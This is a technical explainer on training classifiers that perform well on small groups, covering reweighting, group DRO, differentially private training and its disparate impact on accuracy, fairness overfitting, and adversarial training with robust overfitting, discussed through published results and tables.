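In CelebA, which has four groups, each blond man gets a weight of about 29 and each woman who is not blond gets a weight of about 0.57. All four groups then have the same total weight, so labeling every man "not blond" adds 25 percentage points to the weighted error. The weighted average estimates the loss in a population where the groups are equally large.

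Importance sampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws examples from small groups more often:

probability of drawing a particular example from group g = 1/(m × n_g).

A batch of 64 images then contains 16 blond men on average. With uniform sampling, about half of all batches would contain none.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the model with the smallest value of

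max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies each weight by exp(ν × the group's loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant ν sets how fast the weights change. A group with a high loss gains weight until its loss falls, even if it is not the smallest group.

This matters when some groups are harder than others. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared the methods on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The smallest group consists of sentences that do follow but contain a word such as "never", which usually signals a contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling of all groups, and 77.7% with group DRO.

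### Networks that fit every example

All three methods are meant for models that have to make some errors, and they change where those errors fall. An interpolating network makes no errors on its training data. Its training loss is close to zero in every group, so it already nearly minimizes the average loss, the weighted average loss and the worst-group loss.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most of the weights. L2 regularization (weight decay) restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units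 during training, did not.

Weights can still matter in practice because their effect fades slowly during training. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language network, for three or four passes over the training data, but under the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. In networks with batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, some effect remained after 1,000 passes.

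Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with group DRO. The table gives their worst-group accuracies on CelebA for a ResNet-50.

| Regularization | Ordinary, train | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, train | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With standard regularization, group DRO made no difference on test data. Strong L2 regularization alone nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group was low on both. Combining the two methods raised worst-group test accuracy but lowered average test accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%. Some such drop may be unavoidable. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that relying on a misleading feature can improve predictions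 on data from the same source as the training data.

Reweighting can still help somewhat when networks fit all their training examples. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, such a network reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy with group DRO, compared with 60.0% without it.

### Why the final solution can ignore the weights

The simplest case is a linear classifier that can separate two classes perfectly. When it trains on the usual logistic or cross-entropy loss, its boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights do not change this boundary, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do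 not move the nearest examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse the effect formally and extend the theory to learned weights.

The shape of the loss explains why the effect fades gradually. For an example that the classifier gets right by a large margin z, the logistic loss is about e^(−z). A weight w turns this into

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

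which is the loss of an unweighted example with a margin smaller by ln w. A blond man has about 52 times the weight of a woman who is not blond, and ln 52 is only about 4. Training keeps increasing all the margins, so this fixed difference matters less and less.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. A weight of 52 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 52, however large the margin is, so the weights still affect the boundary. In an idealized task with one rare class, they prove that the largest-margin classifier misclassifies at least an eighth of balanced test data, while the error with the new loss shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The proof requires weights close to the cube of the imbalance, far larger than the usual ones. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

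Group DRO changes its weights during training, so the argument about repeated examples does not cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a more general result for models that predict numbers with a squared loss. For a linear model with more parameters than training examples, the argument is as follows:

1. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights affect only the sizes of these multiples.
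2. If no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one combination of them, added to the starting parameters, fits every label.
3. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at the same parameters as ordinary training.

Weighting the examples changes the course of training but not the final parameters. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, where ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. They extend the proof to very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. Adding L2 regularization changes little unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss still falls below a small value ε, predictions differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order √ε at most. This is consistent with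 the CelebA results, where L2 regularization helped group DRO only once it was strong enough to stop the network from fitting all the training data. But the theorem assumes unlimited training time, so it does not rule out gains from early stopping.

These proofs explain why weights stop mattering, but not why the final solution is bad for small groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorizing few examples. A network that labels every man "not blond" has to memorize only the 1,387 blond men. One that classifies men by hair colour may have to memorize every photograph in which the colour is unclear, and there could be many more of those.

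In experiments with importance weighting on CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, although it did not fit all the training data. Worst-group error rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit all of it, while average error fell. On artificial data, increasing model size no longer harmed the worst group when all the groups were equally large.

This suggests discarding data from the larger groups instead of giving the smallest one more weight. Keeping 1,387 images from each group leaves only 3.4% of CelebA, but half of the remaining men are blond, so a network that used the shortcut would have to memorize half of the men. A large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Byrd and Lipton had also found that removing examples changes a network's predictions even when weighting them does not.

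### Fix the training behaviour, then make it carry over

Kulynych and colleagues turn distributional generalization into a two-step design rule. They first choose a method, such as importance sampling, that produces the desired behaviour on the training data. They then modify the training so that the model must behave similarly on new data, for example by using DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise. The next table adds reweighting to the earlier comparison of SGD and DP-SGD on CelebA's blond men, again without weight decay or early stopping.

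| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99% | 42% |
| SGD with importance weighting | 99% | 49% |
| SGD with importance sampling | 100% | 38% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 96% | 85% |

With SGD, accuracy on the training images had almost no room to improve, and the changes on test images could be due to chance because only 180 of those images show blond men. With DP-SGD, importance sampling raised the low accuracy on the training images, and most of the improvement carried over to the test images.

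A developer can also allow for the gap between training and test accuracy instead of removing it. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) add C/√n_g to each group's loss in group DRO, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The smallest groups get the largest addition because they usually have the largest gaps. With strong L2 regularization on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, which has 56 training images, and by 1.0 point in the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

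### Gradient noise compared with L2 regularization

When privacy isn't required, Kulynych and colleagues drop the clipping from DP-SGD and keep only the noise. Without clipping, nothing limits a single example's influence on the model, so the privacy guarantee and the bound on the gap between training and test behavior are lost. Adding noise alone is therefore a heuristic, like L2 regularization, and only experiments can justify it.

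They tested it on CelebA, MultiNLI, UTKFace (photographs of faces, grouped by sex and race), iNaturalist (photographs of living things, in groups such as birds and fungi) and CivilComments (online comments, some of them toxic). The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, L2 | 73.0% | 86.3% | 41.8% | 57.4% | 67.9% |
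| Importance sampling, L2 | 82.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| Importance sampling, noise | 84.9% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Importance weighting, L2 | 89.0% | 86.5% | 67.6% | 65.7% | 68.1% |
| Importance weighting, noise | 88.5% | 88.5% | 70.9% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO, L2 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 75.9% |
| Group DRO, noise | 83.3% | 87.5% | 56.4% | 71.3% | 78.0% |

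Noise did better than L2 regularization in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in the other four. Its average advantage was 1.2 percentage points across all five datasets, but only 0.1 points without CivilComments.

The largest loss, 10.9 points for group DRO on iNaturalist, may be less serious than it looks. One iNaturalist group has 55 test images, and the two scores exactly match 37 and 31 correct answers out of 55. If that was the worst group in both cases, the loss amounts to six more misclassified images. The CelebA differences are also small for a group of 180 test images, even though Kulynych and colleagues averaged over three random splits of the data.

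The gains on CivilComments are harder to attribute to a small test set, because its smallest group has more than 6,000 test comments. But L2 regularization may be a weak baseline on CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues had found that a stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, and Kulynych and colleagues used BERT on both datasets. Kulynych and colleagues also quote better results for group DRO with L2 regularization from a 2022 paper by Idrissi and colleagues: 86.9% on CelebA, 69.9% on CivilComments and 78.0% on MultiNLI. Group DRO with noise is 3.6 points below these results on CelebA, 1.4 points above on CivilComments and level on MultiNLI.

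The experiments used separate validation data to choose the strength of the noise or penalty for every method and to decide when to stop training. In principle, the design rule should let a developer rely on the training data instead, but the experiments did not test that. The validation sets are also small, with only 182 blond men in CelebA's. Kulynych and colleagues saw validation and test accuracy differ by up to 5% and warn against reading much into the exact order of the methods. The table suggests that gradient noise is a reasonable alternative to L2 regularization and is worth trying on text in particular.

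### Balanced data and newer methods

Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple data-balancing methods achieve competitive worst-group accuracy. Importance sampling with L2 regularization is one such method. Importance sampling with noise was clearly better only on CivilComments, and its improvement on CelebA was less certain. Discarding data is even simpler. The large network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on 3.4% of CelebA in 2020 had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, the same as importance sampling with noise, although the two experiments used different networks.

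Most of these methods require a group label for every training example. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that needs group labels only for the validation data. The method weights each training example individually, based on how well it fits a reference distribution. On Waterbirds, birds whose backgrounds are near the boundary between land and water keep a fairly high weight, even if they belong to a large group. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a coloured version of MNIST than other methods given the same information, and competitive accuracy on CivilComments.

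Generative classifiers use no group labels and do not reweight anything. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label, and then chooses the label y with the highest value of

probability of x given y × probability of y.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers are less likely to rely on shortcuts. An ordinary classifier can reach a low loss on most images by using the background to classify the bird, or the person's sex to classify the hair, and then has little left to learn from those images. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the bird or the hair.

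The next table shows their worst-group accuracies. The class-balanced method samples each label equally often, without using groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Class-balanced training | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% |

The advantage is very large on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it is only half a point over class balancing, which amounts to about one blond man in the test set. On CivilComments, overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The scores are lower than those of Kulynych and colleagues on the two datasets that both papers use, but they don't allow a fair ranking of the methods because the test conditions differed. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and chose settings without group labels, whereas Kulynych and colleagues started from pretrained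 networks and had group labels throughout.

### Whether a smaller gap explains the gains

Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success of gradient noise to distributional generalization. They argue that noise narrows the gap, so the effect of reweighting carries over to new data. Some of the narrowing follows from arithmetic. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that classifies 84.9% of new blond men correctly has a gap of at most 15.1 points in that group, compared with 57 points for plain SGD. But the same limit applies to any method with good test accuracy, so it does not explain why one method scores a few points higher than another. Importance sampling with L2 regularization, for example, has a gap of at most 17.6 points.

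Noise may instead help by preserving the effect of the weights on training. If noise stops the network from fitting every example, the network still has to make some errors, and the weights continue to determine where they fall. The smaller gap would then be partly a by-product. The theorem by Zhai and colleagues gives this explanation some support, since it implies that L2 regularization makes a difference in very wide networks only when it noticeably worsens the training fit. Noise could also lead training to a different solution that relies less on shortcuts.

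Separating these explanations would require each group's training accuracy for the noisy runs, which Kulynych and colleagues do not report. If noise works by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy, noisy and L2-regularized models should have similar training accuracy on the worst group, but the noisy models' accuracy should drop less on new data. If the gain comes from the weights, the noisy models should already be more accurate on the worst group in training. Early stopping complicates the comparison because every method used it. In the 2019 CelebA experiment, early-stopped group DRO had slightly higher worst-group accuracy in testing (88.3%) than in training (85.1%). When accuracy does not drop on test data, any gain from adding noise would have to come from something other than narrowing the gap.

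## Fairness across groups under differentially private training

Developers who have to protect the people in the training data need DP-SGD's clipping as well as its noise. Training with both lowers accuracy, often much more for some groups than for others, an effect known as disparate impact. This seems to contradict the results of Kulynych and colleagues, who used DP-SGD to improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

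### Why clipping and noise weigh most on rare examples

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) first demonstrated the effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained networks to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Switching to DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They found the same pattern when classifying tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English for training. Every model learned the tweets in standard American English almost perfectly, but the private models lost much more accuracy than the non-private model on those in African-American English.

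To study why private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than others, "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" cuts the number of 8s in MNIST's training set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network classified 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so the large drop required both. A network trained on few 8s fits them badly, which makes their gradients large. Without clipping, they remain large enough to outweigh the noise. Clipped gradients without noise still move the network in a useful direction, so it gradually learns the digit.

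Combining clipping with noise is so harmful because it leaves the rare class with little influence relative to the noise. A batch of 256 images contained about two 8s and 28 of each common digit. After each image's gradient was clipped to length 1, the 8s could contribute at most about 2 to the summed gradient in any direction, and a common digit up to 28, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. Over 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for a common digit fell from 23 to 11. For 8s it fell only from 170 to 110, so the network was still far from fitting them. Training for longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the accuracy gap.

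Group size is only part of the explanation. In the same paper's experiment on iNaturalist, reptiles were fairly rare in the training data, yet the private model classified them well. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that found large groups can also suffer if their data are complex and produce long gradients. It also describes another explanation, which is that clipping shortens some gradients more than others and so can turn their sum towards a direction that suits the examples with short gradients.

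### Similar accuracy on old and new data, unequal accuracy across groups

The group-level theorem from Kulynych and colleagues limits only how much a group's average accuracy can differ between training data and new data. A private model can therefore be accurate for some groups and inaccurate for others, as long as each group's accuracy is similar on both kinds of data.

Their CelebA results show this. For each training method, the table gives the largest accuracy gap between any two of the four groups defined by sex and hair colour.

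| Training method | Largest difference, training images | Largest difference, test images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 point | 58 points |
| SGD with importance sampling | 0 points | 61 points |
| DP-SGD | 58 points | 71 points |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 8 points | 7 points |

DP-SGD is the least fair of the four methods on test images, which is consistent with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's findings. But unlike with ordinary SGD, most of its unfairness is already visible in training, where a developer can try to correct it.

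Going by the paper's group accuracies, importance sampling lowered DP-SGD's overall test accuracy from about 95% to about 91%. Accuracy on blond men rose by 56 percentage points, but the test set has only 180 of them, so this amounts to about 100 more correct classifications. The model also classified about 450 more blond women correctly, but nearly 1,300 fewer people without blond hair.

### DP-IS-SGD and the cost of sampling small groups more often

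Kulynych and colleagues call the combined method DP-IS-SGD. It keeps the clipping and noise of DP-SGD but changes how examples enter a batch. With m groups, an average sampling rate p, and a group g that makes up a share q of the data,

probability that a given example from group g enters the batch = p/(m × q).

Each group then supplies the same number of examples on average, and the average batch size does not change. But a privacy guarantee has to hold for everyone in the data, so the highest sampling rate determines it. For CelebA's blond men, who are 0.85% of the training images, that rate is 1/(4 × 0.0085) ≈ 29 times the average. The table gives the same calculation for the other datasets in the paper's experiments on disparate impact.

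| Dataset | Groups | Smallest group's share | Highest rate relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 10 | 3.3% | 3 |
| Adult (census records) | 4 | 3.6% | 7 |
| CelebA | 4 | 0.85% | 29 |
| iNaturalist | 13 | 0.06% | 137 |

A rule of thumb for DP-SGD shows what this costs. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give it as

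ε ≈ sampling rate × √(number of steps)/noise setting.

To keep ε the same on CelebA, a developer would need about 29 times as much noise or about 1/860 as many steps. The rule is rough, but it fits the Adult experiment, in which Kulynych and colleagues raised the noise setting from 1 to 5 to match DP-SGD's ε.

The reported ε measures the protection of the least protected people, who are the members of the smallest group. In the CelebA example, the method samples a blond man about 52 times as often as a woman who is not blond, so her guarantee is much stronger than the reported one. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that accounting for each person's privacy loss separately might give a tighter analysis.

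On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD reduced the largest accuracy difference between groups by 40 to 60 points compared with DP-SGD at a similar ε, but average accuracy was about 8 points lower. It also reduced the difference on iNaturalist, but overall accuracy fell sharply, probably because the smallest group, 309 images of protozoa, was sampled at a very high rate. The paper is inconsistent about UTKFace. Its main text reports results similar to CelebA's, but its appendix says the accuracy differences between groups were similar with and without importance sampling. A small effect would be unsurprising, since UTKFace's largest group has only seven times as many images as its smallest.

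Kulynych and colleagues also compare DP-IS-SGD with non-private methods on worst-group accuracy. DP-IS-SGD beat importance sampling with L2 regularization on CelebA (86.0% against 82.4%), CivilComments (70.4% against 64.3%) and MultiNLI (72.3% against 70.4%), and did worse on UTKFace and iNaturalist. They conclude that privacy and robustness across groups are compatible. The results on the two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, are poor evidence for this because the noise setting there was at most 0.01. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed settings of 0.6 to 0.8 to keep ε in single digits, so the text models were trained with clipping but had practically no privacy.

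*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) introduced another method, DP-SGD-F, which adapts the clipping length to each group. Kulynych and colleagues could not get good results with DP-SGD-F on images, so they compared the methods on the Adult dataset, where a simple classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

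| Method | ε | Largest difference between groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 66.0 points | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 0.66 | 85.2 points | 80.2% |
| DP-SGD-F | 0.70 | 65.7 points | 83.2% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 0.71 | 24.6 points | 76.6% |

DP-SGD-F is meant to stop privacy from harming some groups more than others, and it brings the accuracy gap between groups back to the level of ordinary SGD with almost no loss of overall accuracy. DP-IS-SGD also reduces the unfairness already present in ordinary SGD, but its accuracy is barely above the 75.5% of a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. That rule would be useless, with a gap of 100 points, because the four groups combine sex with income class and it would be wrong about everyone in the two high-income groups.

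### What theory rules out

Some unfairness may be unavoidable under privacy. Cummings and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for some data, a method that is private with δ = 0 and always fair must output a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. With δ = 0, any model that a method can produce from one training set, it can also produce from every other. So a method that must never produce an unfair model can use only models that are fair on any data, such as a constant classifier.

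Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, object that this result depends on unrealistic conditions, since developers rarely use δ = 0 and nobody expects perfect fairness every time. They study a population with a few large subpopulations and very many tiny ones. Each subpopulation has its own label, which reveals nothing about the labels of the others. They prove that for some populations of this kind, a private method with ε below 1.11 can have an overall error under 2.5% while its error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The theorem assumes the method makes no mistakes on any subpopulation that appears more than once in the training data.

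A short calculation for δ = 0 shows where such limits come from. Suppose a subpopulation has k training examples, and its label is equally likely to be "animal" or "object". Let a be the probability that the model is right if the label is "animal", and b the probability that it is right if the label is "object". Switching all k labels changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε), so

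a ≤ e^(kε) × (1 − b),

b ≤ e^(kε) × (1 − a).

Adding these and rearranging gives an average error of at least 1/(1 + e^(kε)).

| Examples in the subpopulation | Lowest possible error, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 26.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Sanyal and colleagues prove a related limit that allows for a nonzero δ. It applies to subpopulations with fewer than about 0.69/ε examples, or about seven at ε = 0.1.

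Kulynych and colleagues reply that this limit vanishes for groups of more than 100 examples, even at ε = 0.1, and that all their groups are larger than that. They add that such limits don't conflict with their theorem, which concerns only the difference between training and new data.

The reply is correct for blond men, because their 1,387 photographs share one visible feature and one label. It would be less convincing for a large group whose members have little in common. In one example from Sanyal and colleagues, the disadvantaged group is a fifth of the population but is made up of 100,000 subpopulations, nearly all of which appear fewer than five times in the training data. The relevant count is the number of training examples from which the model can learn the same thing. In experiments on CelebA, Sanyal and colleagues divided the photographs into small subpopulations in two ways, using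 different sets of 11 attributes. The subpopulation sizes were similar in both divisions, but private training greatly reduced accuracy on the smallest subpopulations in only one of them.

The lower bounds also don't explain most of the disparity that researchers have measured. At ε = 6.23, no such bound rules out learning to recognize 8s from 500 examples, yet DP-SGD misclassified 23% of 8s. A better private training method might therefore make far fewer errors.

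Very strong privacy can also make a model fair by making it inaccurate for every group. On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found only a small difference in accuracy between typical and unusual images at very low ε, where the network was inaccurate on both. Among models with at least 75% accuracy, the difference grew as privacy became stronger.

### Whether better private training removes the disparity

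Berrada and colleagues trained private classifiers that were nearly as accurate as non-private ones and found no systematic increase in unfairness. They took a network pretrained on 14 million public images and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on chest X-rays, using very large batches and carefully tuning the amount of noise. They measured AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to a random one without it.

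| X-ray collection | Non-private | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

Berrada and colleagues compared the AUC for each age, sex and race group with the AUC for the whole population, averaging over 20 training runs. The differences were about the same for the private models at ε = 8 as for the non-private ones. Results for small groups varied more, in both directions. They caution that this similarity between private and non-private models may require groups of some minimum size, and that the privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining images.

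Pretraining alone can't explain this. For CelebA, Kulynych and colleagues also started with a pretrained network, yet after training with DP-SGD it classified only 29% of new blond men correctly. Their small batches, which averaged 16 images, may be part of the reason. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrow the gap between groups, though they also raise ε. The tasks also differ, since the shortcut "men are not blond" fails specifically for blond men.

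De Oliveira and colleagues offered another explanation in 2023. Most earlier studies had chosen settings such as the learning rate for ordinary training and then reused them for private training. When de Oliveira's team tuned the settings for the private model itself, the disparate impact did not necessarily occur.

Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings for each. Before tuning, private training significantly widened the accuracy difference between groups on four of the six. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets and narrowed the accuracy difference on three, but it removed the harm caused by privacy on only one, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. It still gave more predictable results than reusing the settings of a non-private model. Tuning also reduces privacy, because the chosen settings can reveal something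 about the data.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. On Adult, private training widened the difference in accuracy but not in AUC, and on an employment dataset it did the opposite. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people within a group, so two groups can have the same AUC but very different error rates if the model uses one cut-off score for both. The X-ray results therefore show that private models can rank patients in every group about as well as non-private ones, but not whether the models would make equally many wrong diagnoses.

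Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for small groups in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*. They tested five standard fairness methods, with and without differential privacy, on six datasets of records about people and one artificial dataset. Differential privacy reliably made membership inference harder. Accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups but fell to the level of random guessing for others, often the underrepresented ones. The groups again combine a personal attribute with the outcome to be predicted, so a model that leans towards the more common outcome will do very badly on some of them.

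Members of small groups were also easier to attack when the model was trained without differential privacy. In an approximate analysis, Suleymanov and colleagues find that a training example's effect on the model's output for that example is inversely proportional to the number of training examples in its group. A member of a group of 50 would then be ten times as exposed as a member of a group of 500. Private training therefore often reduces accuracy most for the people who most need its protection. Some of the fairness methods lowered the privacy risk for particular groups, and others shifted it from one group to another.

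### Fairness measures that hold in training and fail on new data

Many fairness methods add a constraint or penalty to training, for example to equalize error rates between women and men. They rely on the result carrying over to new people. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns that a classifier that meets such a constraint on its training data is likely to violate it slightly on new data from the same source. One remedy is to choose the strength of the constraint using separate validation data.

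The problem could be worse for large networks, because a penalty on differences in training error has no effect once a network fits every training label. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, using a network trained to detect five conditions in CheXpert's X-rays. The table shows the average difference in AUC between men and women.

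| Penalty during training | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Unequal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Unequal rates of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that such penalties can make a network less fair on new data. The test column supports this, but the test set has only 234 X-rays, which radiologists labelled separately. The penalties changed very little on the validation set, a random fifth of the main collection with about 45,000 X-rays. It is safer to conclude that the penalties did not help, since the difference in training was close to zero without them.

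Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found a difference between training and test fairness for every method they tried on the COMPAS records, especially with few training examples. Some fairness methods doubled it compared with ordinary training. They also prove an upper bound on this difference for one measure, the gap between two groups' average predictions. In its simplest form, the bound grows with the information that the model contains about its training inputs, and with a term for the two group sizes n₀ and n₁ that is roughly

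1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2).

For 1,000 people, this term is 0.004 if the two groups are equal in size and 0.020 if one has 950 members and the other 50. The bound is therefore about five times as large for the unequal groups, given the same amount of information.

Differential privacy limits how much the difference between two groups' average predictions can change between training and new data. By the group-level theorem, if a method has stability Δ, this change is at most 2Δ, averaged over training runs. A developer who doesn't want the drawbacks of private training can use more specialized methods. *FIFA* (2022) describes one, based on classification margins, that made fairness constraints carry over better to new data in both small and large models. The paper adds that many settings will still need better training data.

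### Group labels and the limits of a technical fix

DP-IS-SGD requires a group label for every training example because the sampling rate depends on the group. A developer can privately estimate each group's overall share of the data, but still needs the individual labels. Many organizations do not record attributes such as race, and collecting them creates another sensitive dataset. Tuning the settings of DP-SGD for accuracy works less reliably but requires no group labels.

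Labels also help only the groups that someone has defined. In the X-ray experiment, the penalty on unequal loss narrowed the test difference between men and women but widened the differences between age groups. If the model had behaved similarly on training and test data, a developer could have seen the wider age differences in training, but only by comparing the age groups.

Kulynych and colleagues similarly limit their claims. They treat unequal accuracy as one kind of harm among many, a lower quality of service for some groups, and don't claim that their framework can address the others. They warn against "fairness-washing", or using a technical improvement to make a system look fair. They also believe that the people in all their datasets about humans probably never consented to the data collection, which no training method can fix.

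## Resistance to adversarial inputs and poisoned training data

An attacker can alter an input after training so that a classifier mislabels it, or alter the training data so that the classifier learns something wrong. A small gap between training and test behaviour makes attacks on inputs easier to measure but does not prevent them. Stability, which limits how much one training example can change the model, also limits attacks on the training data.

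### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice such a change, but an ordinary network may misclassify nearly every altered image.

Adversarial training uses altered images to make the network more resistant. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

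min over θ of the sum over training examples (x, y) of [max over allowed changes u of loss(f_θ(x + u), y)].

The inner maximum is the most harmful change to each image, and the outer minimum makes the network as accurate as possible despite such changes. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start with a small random change to the image.
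2. Compute how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example ten times.

The network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. Its robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under attack, and its robust error is the share it misclassifies.

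In ordinary training, a large network's test error usually keeps falling for as long as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, the robust test error can rise while robustness on the training images is still improving. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% with further training. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets.

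| Data | Largest change per colour value | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic, because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test set. Even so, early stopping made plain adversarial training as good as TRADES, a newer method with a reported robust error of 43.4%. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when they trained it to the end. Changing the network's size did not prevent robust overfitting, and neither weight penalties nor standard data augmentation did better than early stopping.

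### An attack as a test function

Robust overfitting is a difference between training and test behaviour, so distributional generalization covers it. Let A_θ(x) be the altered image that an attack produces from x against a model with parameters θ. The test function is

φ(z; θ) = 1 if f_θ(A_θ(x)) differs from the label y, and 0 otherwise.

Its average over training images is the robust training error, and its average over new images is the robust test error. If a training method has a gap of Δ, these two errors differ by at most Δ, averaged over training runs.

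The bound covers even attacks devised after the model was trained. A developer can therefore estimate how often a new attack would succeed on unseen images by trying it on the training images, without collecting and labelling more.

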